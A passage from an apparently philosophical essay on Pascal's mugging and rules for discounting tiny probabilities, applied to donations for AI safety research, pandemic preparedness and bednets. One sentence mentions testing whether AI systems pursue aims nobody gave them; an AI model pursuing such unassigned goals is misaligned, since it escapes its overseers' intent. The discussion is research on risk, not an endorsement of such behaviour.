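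According to what she calls the Low Risks Argument, existential catastrophes are so unlikely that we should ignore them. She replies that Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. Even the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI is ten times Buffon's threshold. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the danger altogether. But these are all baseline risks, and a donor may accept them all and still think the chance that their own gift prevents a catastrophe is too small to count.

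Another possibility, called the Small Future Argument, is that too little of the future remains after discounting, because ignoring unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds removes the largest estimates of how many people there could be. Kosonen replies that Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimates are large enough without those scenarios. With 10¹⁴ future people, the $10,000 gift is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities could therefore divide the size of the future by a thousand and still prefer the gift to bednets, provided that she counts the gift's chance of making a difference.

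The future may also hold far fewer than 10¹⁴ people if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, humanity has about a 2-in-10⁴⁴ chance of lasting another million years, a chance any discounter would ignore. With ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people falls to about a trillion. The gift is then worth 100 lives, so Kosonen's answer still holds.

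But a discounter has to give up the largest estimates of what is at stake. Tarsney argues that the stakes remain enormous even if the largest future Bostrom describes has only a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of happening. If that future contains 10⁵² lives, the chance is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation. But that probability is below even Monton's threshold, the lowest of the three. A discounter can still be a longtermist, but she can't justify a weak project by imagining a bigger future.

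Kosonen finds the No Difference Argument the strongest. It starts from three possibilities: a catastrophe happens whatever you do, no catastrophe happens whatever you do, or your action decides whether one happens. If the last is improbable enough, a discounter will ignore it and conclude that she can't make a difference. Condorcet would reason this way about the $10,000 gift.

Kosonen objects that ignoring tiny probabilities can make joint efforts fail. In her example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth. Many defence systems together would very probably stop it, but each has only a tiny chance of doing so. If launching costs anything at all, operators who ignore such chances won't launch, and the asteroid hits.

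This gives the discounter a dilemma. If she finds a way to take other people's efforts into account, she can count herself as part of a movement with a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the argument against longtermism fails. If she doesn't, people who follow her rule will let the asteroid hit.

The reply is more convincing for asteroids than for AI. Together, the asteroid operators would very probably succeed, while AI donors who contribute $1 billion between them have only a one-in-100,000 chance on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. That chance is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. At the same rate, the donors would have to raise $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000.

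Judging the joint effort at least separates the $10,000 gift from the pint, because the brewery is only £2 short and more drinkers couldn't raise the chance above one in a quadrillion. A discounter who applies Condorcet's threshold to joint efforts will fund the $1 billion programme, give the $10,000 and refuse the pint. Many longtermists would be happy with that result, but the discounter still has to explain who belongs to the effort, which is no easier here than it was with seat belts.

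### A ceiling on value

Pascal could also refuse the mugger without ignoring any probabilities if his utility is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be for him. Suppose that no number of happy days is worth more than a trillion utils to him, and his wallet is worth one. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of even the best possible life is then worth at most 0.0001 utils, so he keeps the wallet whatever the mugger promises. This works only if the limit is low enough, because with a limit of 10²⁰ utils, the mugger could still win by promising a long enough life.

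Suppose a donor counts every life in full up to a ceiling and nothing above it. A 10⁻⁵ chance of reaching the ceiling is then better than saving 250,000 people only if the ceiling is higher than 25 billion lives. This threshold is the same for the $10,000 gift, because the chance of success and the number of people bednets would save are both 100,000 times smaller. For the pint, the ceiling has to be higher than about 700 billion lives. With a ceiling of 100 billion, she would fund AI safety research and refuse the pint.

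These figures are surprisingly close. A chance of 10⁻¹⁵ is far smaller than 10⁻⁵, but the pint costs only £2, so per pound it is only about thirty times worse than AI safety research on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. Their real estimate may be much higher, and Pascal may have set the stranger's probability far too high. But on these numbers, a ceiling has to fall within quite a narrow range to give the answer most people want.

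You might prefer to put the ceiling on the value of the whole world instead of on the value one donor adds. An example from Tarsney makes this attractive. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has time to build only one kind of spacecraft. Design 1 works only if a certain theory is true, and that theory also implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations. Design 2 works only if a rival theory is true, which implies that we are almost certainly alone. The two theories are equally likely.

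Each design gives humanity an even chance, so they have the same expected value. But with Design 2 there will very probably be a flourishing civilisation somewhere whichever theory is true, while Design 1 carries an even chance of there being none. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, and even to pay extra for it. An upper limit on the world's value would explain why, since a flourishing civilisation would then add less when there are already millions of others.

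Yet a ceiling of this kind can make preventing extinction *more* important. Let the value of a world in which *n* people ever live be

*n* / (*n* + 10¹²),

which gets closer to 1 as *n* grows but never reaches it. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so the value is about 0.09 if humanity dies out now. If another 10¹⁴ people live, it is about 0.99. Preventing extinction therefore adds about 0.9. Saving one extra life adds about 8 × 10⁻¹³ if humanity is about to die out, but only about 10⁻¹⁶ if it has a long future, because the world is then so close to the ceiling that one more life hardly matters.

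If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, the average value of an extra life is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The $10,000 gift is then worth nearly 100,000 lives, about ten times as many as without the ceiling, and the pint is worth about one life instead of a tenth. If the risk is one in six, as Ord believes, an extra life is more likely to be added to a short history and is worth more. The ceiling then lowers the value of the gift to about 650 lives. Both the gift and the pint are still far better than bednets.

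Bounded utility therefore stops the mugger from winning just by increasing his offer, but it doesn't guarantee that extinction risk becomes less important. It also implies that, once a number of lives is large enough, saving that many for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, which Kosonen finds implausible. She also shows that, when value is the sum of people's welfare, a ceiling on utility can favour an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

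### Taking the rest of the world into account

Stochastic dominance, which Wilkinson used in his argument about ancient Egypt, is a much weaker rule than these. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. The rule is not to choose an option that another one dominates.

For example, an even chance of £10 dominates an even chance of £5, because it is just as likely to pay at least £5 and more likely to pay at least £10. A one-in-a-thousand chance of £1 million doesn't dominate £1 for certain, because the certain pound is far more likely to leave you with at least £1. Considered this way, a long shot hardly ever dominates a sure thing, so the rule seems to let you refuse every long shot.

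In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) argues that this changes when you consider your background uncertainty about the rest of the world. In his analogy, a young woman saving for retirement who cares about her total wealth at 65 should consider the fund she is buying together with everything else she may own by then. In the same way, someone who cares about the total value in the world should add the possible results of her action to the value of everything she can't affect.

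Suppose she is choosing between saving one life for certain and a small probability *p* of saving a vast number. She isn't sure how much value the rest of the world contains. Her estimate has an interquartile range of a billion lives, meaning that the middle half of the probability spans a range that wide. The middle of that range will serve as a target for the world's total value.

Saving one life makes the difference to reaching this target only if the rest of the world falls short by less than one life. If the probability is spread evenly over the range, the chance of that is about one in 2 billion. The long shot makes the difference if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by any amount up to the vast payoff, which has a chance of about *p*/2. So the long shot is more likely to make the difference if

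*p*/2 > 1/2,000,000,000,

or if *p* is greater than one in a billion.

For the long shot to dominate, it must be at least as likely to reach every other target, including very high and very low ones. The argument therefore requires a background distribution with heavy tails, in which extreme values don't become rare too quickly. The threshold is then roughly the number of lives you could save for certain, divided by that distribution's interquartile range.

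The threshold therefore rises with the size of the sacrifice. It is one in a billion when the sacrifice is a single life, but $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 lives. With the same background uncertainty, a long shot that costs $1 billion would need at least a one-in-4,000 chance of success before anyone was required to choose it, and AI safety research has only a one-in-100,000 chance. The $10,000 gift falls short by the same factor, because giving less lowers the chance and the sacrifice in proportion. The result is therefore the same whether we judge the donation alone or as part of a joint effort.

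If the interquartile range is more than about 25 billion lives, stochastic dominance requires both donations. If the range is more than about 700 billion, stochastic dominance requires the pint as well. These are the same figures as for a ceiling on the good that a donor can do, and the reason is similar. Making a success larger adds nothing once it would already be large enough to reach almost any target.

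This limit protects Pascal from ever larger promises. Tarsney gives the example of a 10⁻³⁰ chance of an astronomically good future, which stochastic dominance doesn't require you to choose. For that chance to dominate saving even one life, the uncertainty would have to be about 10³⁰ lives. If the uncertainty is smaller, no payoff is large enough to make up for the odds. Stochastic dominance still permits you to take the gamble, and Tarsney thinks this is right because he finds such gambles optional rather than irrational.

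### Constrained Permissivism

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney combines this argument with a view he calls Constrained Permissivism, which says that rational people can have a range of attitudes to long shots. You may have a low ceiling on utility, or one so high that you follow expected value in every case you are likely to face. You may also have no preference between a long shot and a safe option.

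A person can have no preference between two options without thinking they are equally good. If they were equally good, adding £1 to one would make it the better choice. But someone with no preference between a career in AI safety and one in development economics might still have none if one of them paid another £1 a year.

Tarsney excludes two extremes. One is being so fanatical that you would give up any prize you won in the St Petersburg gamble for a new ticket. The other is being so opposed to fanaticism that a small enough change in probability never outweighs a large enough sure benefit, which would make your preferences cyclical.

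Someone with no settled preferences could still drift into a bad result one choice at a time. To prevent this, Tarsney treats preferences as plans. Before the dealer's coin lands, Pascal mustn't plan to exchange every possible prize for another ticket, but he needn't decide exactly which prizes he would keep. If he later refuses a new ticket to keep a prize, he mustn't then exchange that prize for a ticket plainly worse than the one he refused.

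In principle, this would leave donors free to accept or refuse any of the three long shots. Tarsney thinks they have less freedom in practice, because a permissivist still has to respect stochastic dominance, and real background uncertainty is very large. Our uncertainty about how many people have ever lived and how well their lives went amounts to the value of billions of lives. He also counts animals, which makes the uncertainty much larger even if the average vertebrate matters only a ten-thousandth as much as a person, because so many have lived and we know so little about whether their lives were good or bad.

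Tarsney considers a donor with $3,500, roughly what it costs to save a life through the best public health charities. On a cautious estimate of what biosecurity spending can achieve, $3,500 lowers the risk of extinction by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. On a more optimistic estimate, in which $100 billion lowers the risk by one percentage point, $3,500 lowers it by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He then divides both figures by a hundred, because humanity might survive the century and still not achieve a vast future, and gets 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

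Suppose the background uncertainty is 10¹⁴ lives. The threshold for giving up one life is then 10⁻¹⁴, which lies between the two estimates. Tarsney thinks the donation probably meets this threshold. If the donor gives the optimistic estimate even a 1% chance of being right, that alone adds 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to the overall probability, which is enough. Someone suspicious of tiny probabilities can accept this step, because 1% isn't tiny. But the result depends on the amount of background uncertainty. If it were only a billion lives, the donation would be optional on either estimate.

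At any moment, you might be carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity, without having any symptoms. If the future is valuable enough, expected value theory could require you to avoid restaurants for the rest of your life and wear full protective equipment to work. A permissivist, who thinks we may ignore probabilities below some threshold, can refuse these precautions because they are burdensome and the reduction in risk is probably too small to meet that threshold, however valuable the future is.

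The pint is a harder case because it is cheap. With 10¹⁴ lives of uncertainty, stochastic dominance requires Pascal to buy it if surviving the plague guarantees a vast future. If he follows Tarsney and allows only a 1% chance of that, the pint is close to the threshold. If he gave the stranger's story a probability of one in 10²⁰, he would be free to refuse, even if the stranger added the Milky Way to the stakes.

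Not everyone has to accept the argument, because it assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of every life in it, including the lives of animals that died millions of years ago, with no extra weight for people alive today. If someone cares only about the difference she makes, she can leave the rest of the world out of the calculation, and the requirement no longer applies to her. It would also no longer apply to anyone who learned exactly how much value the rest of the world contains. Wilkinson objected to this odd dependence on irrelevant facts.

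### The rules compared

The table assumes that 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity survives, and that the money would otherwise go to bednets. "Optional" means that the rule permits either choice.

| Rule | $1 billion for AI safety (10⁻⁵) | $10,000 for AI safety (10⁻¹⁰) | Balfour's pint (10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Fund | Fund | Buy |
| Ignore a difference below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
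| Ignore a difference below 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Fund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Condorcet's threshold, applied to joint efforts | Fund | Fund | Refuse |
| Ignore a difference below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Fund | Fund | Buy |
| Tail discounting, ignoring 0.01% at each end | Fund | Fund | Buy |
| Ceiling of 100 billion lives on the good a donor does | Fund | Fund | Refuse |
| Ceiling on the value of the world, as in the formula | Fund | Fund | Buy |
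| Stochastic dominance, uncertainty of 1 billion lives | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Stochastic dominance, uncertainty of 100 billion lives | Fund | Fund | Optional |
| Stochastic dominance, uncertainty of 100 trillion lives | Fund | Fund | Buy |

Constrained Permissivism gives the same results as stochastic dominance here, because it leaves the donor free wherever dominance doesn't decide the matter.

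Rejecting fanaticism does not by itself justify rejecting AI safety research. Only Buffon's threshold rules out the $1 billion programme, and it would also rule out most precautions that airlines take. The $10,000 gift is easier to reject, but mainly under a rule that considers each donor in isolation. The pint is surprisingly hard to refuse. Three of the rules would let Pascal keep his £2 while supporting both donations, but each depends on a number or grouping that is easy to dispute.

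All these rules assume that Pascal's probability of one in a quadrillion is correct. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* suggests that this assumption may be the mistake. It criticises discounting as a decision rule partly because discounting gives no advice, or bad advice, about choices below the threshold. For instance, someone with Condorcet's threshold would treat a 10⁻¹⁰ chance and a 10⁻¹⁵ chance as equally worthless, even though the first is 100,000 times more likely.

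Rethink Priorities argues that imprecise evidence is sometimes a better reason to round a probability down to zero, because it can't support any particular small number. A reader of Kosonen's interview recalled believing as a child that moving might accidentally break an atom and cause a nuclear explosion. If the reader hadn't learned to ignore such possibilities, they would have spent a lot of effort keeping still. No evidence could have helped the child determine whether the chance was one in 10¹⁵ or one in 10³⁰.

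Pascal's figure for the pint has the same weakness. He multiplied a one-in-a-billion guess by a one-in-a-million guess, and he could just as easily have made either a thousand times smaller. The 10⁻¹⁰ for the $10,000 gift is also a product of guesses, but larger ones. It multiplies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by a 1% chance that $1 billion would prevent it, and then by the donor's share of that money. It is at least possible to find evidence about numbers of that size.

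## How the evidence for a project differs from a mugger's word

You can fully accept expected value theory and still think that Pascal miscalculated the value of the mugger's offer. He multiplied a probability based on almost no evidence as if he had measured it. If that was his mistake, a longtermist donor with better evidence may not be making it. But some of the arguments for refusing the mugger also count against donating.

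### Claims that are too good to be true

A beer with three reviews, all five stars, probably isn't the best in the world. In 2011 the ranking site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred perfect reviews scored 4.88.

The example comes from *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity researcher GiveWell. He had met many people who thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because any imaginable chance of success would be enough. He replied that donors should treat a rough estimate like a beer with three reviews.

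Suppose that before you hear any estimate, your expectations about what an action will achieve follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance *s*². Someone then gives you an estimate *e*, and its possible error follows a bell curve with variance *v*. Bayes's rule gives an adjusted value of

*e* × *s*² / (*s*² + *v*).

Let *s* be 1 and the estimate 10. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, *v* is 0.01 and the adjusted value is 9.9, so you can take the estimate almost literally. A standard deviation of 1 gives an adjusted value of 5, and a standard deviation of 10 gives about 0.1.

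With a mugger, the possible error is as large as the promise, because the true value could easily be zero. If he promises *X*, then *v* is *X*² and the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A promise of 1 is worth 0.5, a promise of 10 about 0.1, and a promise of 1,000 about 0.001. Whenever the error grows in proportion to the promise, promising more eventually makes the offer worth less. Assuming a 99.99% chance that he is talking nonsense wouldn't have the same effect, because he could offset this by multiplying his offer by 10,000.

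Unfortunately for longtermists, the formula is just as hard on the $10,000 gift to AI safety. Suppose $10,000 gifts have a standard deviation of three lives. Bednets would save 2.5 lives, and if the error in that figure has a standard deviation of one life, the adjusted value is 2.25. With 10¹⁴ future people, the AI gift is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. If the error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is

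10,000 × 9 / (9 + 10⁸) ≈ 0.0009 lives.

Averaging *n* independent estimates reduces the error by dividing *v* by *n*. But the donor would need about 11 million of them for the adjusted estimate to reach even half of the 10,000 lives. Even if researchers could measure the gift's value to within 10%, the formula would still reduce their estimate to less than a tenth of a life.

That can't be right, because anyone who had really measured 10,000 lives to within 10% would conclude that some gifts do far more good than they had thought. The bell curve causes the error by making an effect of 10,000 lives practically impossible from the start. Toby Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates but denied that this kind of curve suits Pascal's mugging.

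GiveWell also allows for a bell curve over powers of ten, which makes very large effects rare but not impossible. Suppose a typical $10,000 gift saves a tenth of a life, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the error in the AI estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of 100. The adjusted estimate then has a median of one life, but its long upper tail raises the average to about eight. The AI gift still beats bednets, but by about three to one instead of 4,000 to one. If the error is a factor of 1,000, the average falls to 3.4 lives and the two options are close.

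A mugger's word is weaker evidence than the evidence for a project, because nothing limits the error in his figure. If he promises 10¹⁰⁰ lives and could easily be wrong by a hundred powers of ten, his promise barely changes your prior estimate of how many lives paying him would save.

So the gift's value depends heavily on a curve whose shape nobody knows. Karnofsky admits that he can't identify the right starting point for charities, and he trusts his intuition more than an attempt to write it down. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and now runs Anthropic, commented that expected value is fine as a goal but often a poor method.

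### Looking for the highest number

Estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low can still mislead someone who chooses the option with the highest one. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a choice between three options whose true value is zero. If the errors in your estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average, so the option you choose will on average be worth 0.85 less than you expected.

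A donor who searches many causes for the highest expected value is in the same position, and the roughest estimates can be the most inflated. When Greaves and MacAskill assume 10¹⁴ future people, they estimate that asteroid detection and pandemic spending do less good per dollar than bednets, and that only AI safety does more. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence about the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. AI may be the most urgent problem, but the optimizer's curse would also produce a high and unreliable estimate.

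The comparison may also be unfair to bednets. A child who survives malaria might grow up to reduce the risk of extinction, or increase it. Greaves and MacAskill leave such long-run effects out of the value of bednets, though they think bednets are unlikely to be the best way to improve the far future. Including these effects would probably narrow the gap, since both choices would then have a small chance of an enormous effect.

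### Misjudging the mugger

In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld instead corrects for mistakes about the probability. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Then the average chance that his mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whichever kind he thinks he has met.

If Pascal guesses that the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ happy days. The offer seems to be worth 1.5 utils but is really worth 0.75, less than the wallet, so Pascal should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days for the deal to look equally good, and that offer is really worth about 7,500 utils. Pascal should therefore refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest, because a surprisingly low guess is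 probably too low.

This correction doesn't protect him from the original mugger either. That offer seemed worth 100 utils, and halving it leaves 50. Arnauld tries a more realistic model with larger errors, but the discount is always finite, so a big enough promise can still overcome it. GiveWell's adjustment works only because the discount grows with the promise.

Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that ward off fever and magical machines that might benefit far more people. If the donors are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low about the machines' tiny chance of working, their guesses will be too high on average, because the high guesses add more than the low ones take away. He advises them to usually scale down their estimates for the machines, though the machines may still be the better choice.

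### How many people one person can affect

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason to doubt the mugger more as he promises more. Among a vast number of people, *N*, only a handful can be solely responsible for the fate of all the others, so someone picked at random has a chance of roughly 1/*N* of being in that handful. Before you look at any evidence, then, the probability that you can affect *N* people should shrink in proportion to *N*. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this a leverage penalty.

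If a mugger promises to save *N* lives and the prior probability that he will is 1/*N*, his offer has an expected value of one life, however large *N* is. Only evidence can raise that value, and his word alone raises it very little. Suppose instead that the sky splits open and he appears in the gap, and that this sight is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. Paying him would then be worth about a billion lives.

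One life for five dollars would still be a bargain, and the victim could bring the price down to a penny by asking the mugger to save fewer people. Yudkowsky therefore also keeps the older penalty for complicated hypotheses.

The mugger also argues that you would believe him if the sky split open, so you can't really think his story is as improbable as you claim. Yudkowsky replies that if he saw that happen, he would reconsider how he had set his original probability, but that the mugger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

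The penalty can also make a person impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex people, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Nobody could ever see enough evidence to overcome a penalty that large, so the victim would keep refusing even if he saw the sky burning. Yudkowsky then imagines the same person working as a physicist. A colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly but imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people. Humanity could prevent all those lives by destroying itself now, so the penalty applies, and he concludes that the equations must be false, however well they fit the data.

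Longtermists also say that a few people can affect a vast number. Yudkowsky considers a future that contains 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and depends on the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived so far. Under the leverage penalty, the chance that we are in such a position is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Someone could take this as proof that longtermists are deluded.

Yudkowsky answers that evidence can overcome a penalty of 10⁻⁶⁸. This takes 226 bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. Looking around the room provides far more than that if almost nobody in the vast future will have such an experience. After that, it takes little more evidence to believe that you are one of ten thousand people whose work saves the galaxies, or one in ten million of everyone who has lived so far.

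This answers the general worry that nobody could be in such an important position. But looking around the room doesn't show whether a particular charity can prevent a catastrophe, so a donor still needs evidence about the charity's work to overcome the one in ten million.

A sceptic might add that many people have believed they were saving the world, and nearly all of them were wrong. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to assume you are one of them and then dismiss all your evidence because deluded people would also find it convincing. If you reasoned that way, you could never discover that you were right. His objection seems fair, but a donor can still look for evidence that deluded people usually lack, such as a result that outsiders have checked.

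On the smaller estimate of the future population, the claim isn't very extravagant. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and eight billion are alive today, there are 12,500 future people for each of us. Someone who says that a $10,000 gift saves 10,000 of them in expectation is claiming to save slightly less than one living person's equal share. That is a lot for $10,000, but it is far less than a googolplex of lives.

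### Magic and snow

Kaczmarek thinks the mugger's offer is far-fetched, which is different in kind from being very improbable. Snow in Los Angeles at dawn would surprise us, and so would ten heads in a row from a fair coin, but both would fit what we believe about weather and coins. If the mugger really saved a quadrillion people with a spell, we would have to abandon our best understanding of how the world works.

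His first proposal is that you may ignore an outcome if it would require a great enough change to your picture of the world. But you may be unsure which picture is right. Suppose you have built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, is true, and you think the two are equally likely. If loop quantum gravity is true, the device could destroy the world only by breaking a law of nature, so the outcome seems fairly far-fetched when averaged across the two theories, but you still shouldn't switch the device on.

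Kaczmarek therefore revises the proposal so that you may ignore outlandish outcomes, which are those that can happen only on theories to which you give very little credence, even taken together. You should weigh all other outcomes by their expected value. This lets you refuse the spell and accept the warlord's offer.

He says "may" because magic is still possible and he doesn't want to forbid anyone from betting on it. But he acknowledges that if two bets on magic are equally unlikely and one pays twice as much, you could ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet.

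An engineered pandemic isn't outlandish, because it requires no new laws of nature. An AI catastrophe isn't outlandish either, unless you are almost certain that nobody can build machines far more capable than people. A longtermist who used this rule could still treat part of the payoff as outlandish. For instance, if she thought it very unlikely that computers can be conscious, she could leave digital minds out of the calculation and still count 10¹⁴ human lives.

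The rule also needs a threshold for how low a credence must be before the rule applies. And it doesn't help Pascal in Balfour's pub, because nothing in the mugger's story breaks the laws of physics. Kaczmarek expects any mugger who keeps raising the reward to make fantastic claims eventually, since there is a limit to what one person can do. But Balfour's mugger needs to promise only the ten quadrillion people who might live on Earth, which requires no magic.

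### Invented numbers

Even if it is sensible to worry about an AI catastrophe, the numbers in the calculation may not be sensible. Critics of longtermism complain that it puts the number of deaths bednets prevent, which researchers have measured, into the same formula as the chance that $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe, which is somebody's guess. If you can choose the probability and the size of the future, you can make almost any project look better than bednets. A rival could then make another project look better than AI safety by inventing a danger with even more at stake.

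Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection. They reply that a probability can be unreasonable even if nobody can prove it wrong. With 10¹⁴ future people, $1 billion of AI safety spending needs only about a one-in-400-million chance of averting a catastrophe to do as much good as the same spending on bednets. You could get a lower chance, one in ten billion, by assuming that the risk of catastrophe is 0.001% and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. They think it unreasonable to put both numbers that low, but acknowledge that this is contentious.

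If their estimates of the risk of catastrophe and of the share of it that $1 billion removes are too high by the same factor, that factor would have to be about 63 before bednets were the better use of the money. That margin would be comfortable if the estimates were measurements, but it is less so for guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this thin, you should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and judge one option better than another only if it is better across the whole range. Someone whose range for the $1 billion runs from one in ten billion to one in a thousand couldn't say that AI safety is better or worse than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would go that low, though they are more confident that one in ten billion is unreasonable as a single estimate.

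The formula can't turn a guess into a measurement, as the objection says, but people can improve the guess. They can test whether existing AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, and whether a safety technique stops them from doing so. The results might not reveal the chance of catastrophe, but they could make an estimate of 0.001% more or less credible. Pascal had no such way to test the mugger's claim.

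### Whether the work helps or harms

A second stranger could promise Pascal the same thousand quadrillion happy days for *keeping* his wallet, also with only his word as evidence. This offer matters even if it doesn't exactly cancel the first. Suppose keeping the wallet is 99% as likely to bring the reward as paying is. The expected reward from paying is then larger by 10⁻¹⁸ × 10¹⁸ = 1 util, exactly what the wallet is worth. The first mugger could still make paying the better choice by adding a few zeros to his promise, unless the second stranger did the same.

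Greaves and MacAskill think AI safety researchers are more likely to succeed than to do harm, because they are at least trying to make AI safer. This is a good assumption in most fields. Engineers who try to build bridges usually succeed, partly because they find out when one collapses, but people who try to influence the distant future never find out whether they succeeded.

Greaves and MacAskill raise a version of this worry. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have overlooked the benefits of science and tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. They reply that we can only act on the information we have, and that a calculation can include possibilities we haven't thought of. This is a good reason to keep calculating, but the medieval longtermist could have given the same reply.

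It's easy to think of ways AI safety work could backfire. A technique that makes an AI system do what its users want also makes it a better product, which may attract investment and speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Research into how AI could cause a catastrophe may give someone ideas for causing one. Fewer pandemic preparedness projects have this problem. Altering viruses in a laboratory to study them could start an outbreak, but stockpiling masks almost certainly won't.

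Suppose a donor is 55% confident that her $10,000 will reduce the risk from AI and 45% confident that it will increase it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 10,000 lives to 1,000. That is still 400 times what bednets would achieve, so this uncertainty doesn't make the gift pointless unless help and harm are almost equally likely. But if the percentages are reversed, she should expect a net loss of 1,000 lives. A large future doesn't help her case then, because it makes the possible harm larger as well.

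A donor could fund work that has fewer ways to go wrong, or pay someone to find out which projects help. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such research could be worth funding even if no existing project were better than bednets, because it could make later spending much more effective. A society could also save its money until it knew more. Both research and saving depend on getting an answer before the catastrophe happens, and on governments or philanthropists being willing to act on it.

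## How large the probabilities are for pandemic preparedness and AI safety research

A project's chance of averting a catastrophe is the baseline risk multiplied by the share of that risk the project removes. Knowing how people arrived at these numbers helps a society see which estimates to improve before it spends money. People can measure some of them, as researchers measured the deaths that bednets prevent. They model others by combining measurements with assumptions. Where they can do neither, the number is only a judgement, whether it comes from a well-informed person or, like Pascal's one in a quadrillion, from someone who knows nothing about the subject.

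### Diseases that could kill everyone

Humanity has lasted for more than 200,000 years, so no natural cause can have been very likely to wipe it out in any one century. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000 each year, the chance of surviving this long would have been

(1 − 1/87,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1,

and a higher risk would make our survival more surprising still. Greaves and MacAskill cite a study that uses this record to put humanity's expected future at 87,000 years or more, as far as natural causes go. That is a risk of at most about one in 870 per century from diseases, volcanoes, asteroids and everything else in nature put together. Other species suggest that the risk is lower. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average, which works out at between one in 5,000 and one in 60,000 per century.

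These numbers come from models based on fairly solid measurements. The historical record may understate the risk, since nobody would be here to study it if a plague had killed everyone. More importantly, it contains no engineered viruses, which people who work on pandemic preparedness worry about most.

Ordinary epidemics are also a poor guide to the chance that a pandemic causes human extinction. Suppose that an epidemic comes once a century and kills 1% of the world, or 80 million people. An epidemic that killed everyone would be a hundred times deadlier, which is two tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an epidemic three times rarer, extinction has a one-in-nine chance per century, which can't be right for a species that has survived 2,000 centuries. If each increase makes it a hundred times rarer, the chance is one in 10,000. Records of past epidemics help you choose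 between such figures, but they include very few enormous epidemics, and the pattern may not hold up to extinction.

A catastrophe that killed most people probably wouldn't kill everyone, because the last survivors are the hardest to kill. A disease that infected every person on Earth and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI. The collapse of civilisation would not in itself be extinction, because people live far apart and some depend much less than others on modern institutions. Whatever destroyed those institutions would need another way to reach everyone who was left.

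Greaves and MacAskill think a designed virus might kill so many people that humanity wouldn't recover. They take their figures from a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next hundred years. The results ranged from one in 600,000 to one in 50, a factor of 12,000.

When estimates disagree this much, the choice of average matters. The ordinary average of one in 100 and one in a million is about one in 200, so the lower estimate has almost no effect. The geometric mean averages the powers of ten instead and gives one in 10,000. Greaves and MacAskill use the geometric mean and leave out the method with the highest estimate, which its own authors considered flawed. Their result is about one in 22,000.

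Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is over 700 times higher than the model-based estimate. Ord's figure is a judgement, but the models disagree with each other by several powers of ten, so they don't deserve much more trust.

### What $250 billion would buy

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated how much of the risk money could remove. Using figures from the World Bank, they suggested that $250 billion spent on stronger healthcare systems would cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century by at least a hundredth. With the baseline of one in 22,000, the chance that the money prevents extinction is

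1/22,000 × 1/100 = 1/2,200,000.

A quarter of a trillion dollars therefore buys slightly better odds than you get by wearing a seat belt for 500 miles.

The estimate is deliberately low. It puts the programme's cost at $250 billion, the extreme upper end of what it might be, and the programme would strengthen healthcare broadly rather than focus on preventing extinction. A targeted project might do far better, because preventing extinction only requires saving enough people to keep the species going. Protecting a few isolated communities could therefore matter more than shortening the epidemic everywhere else.

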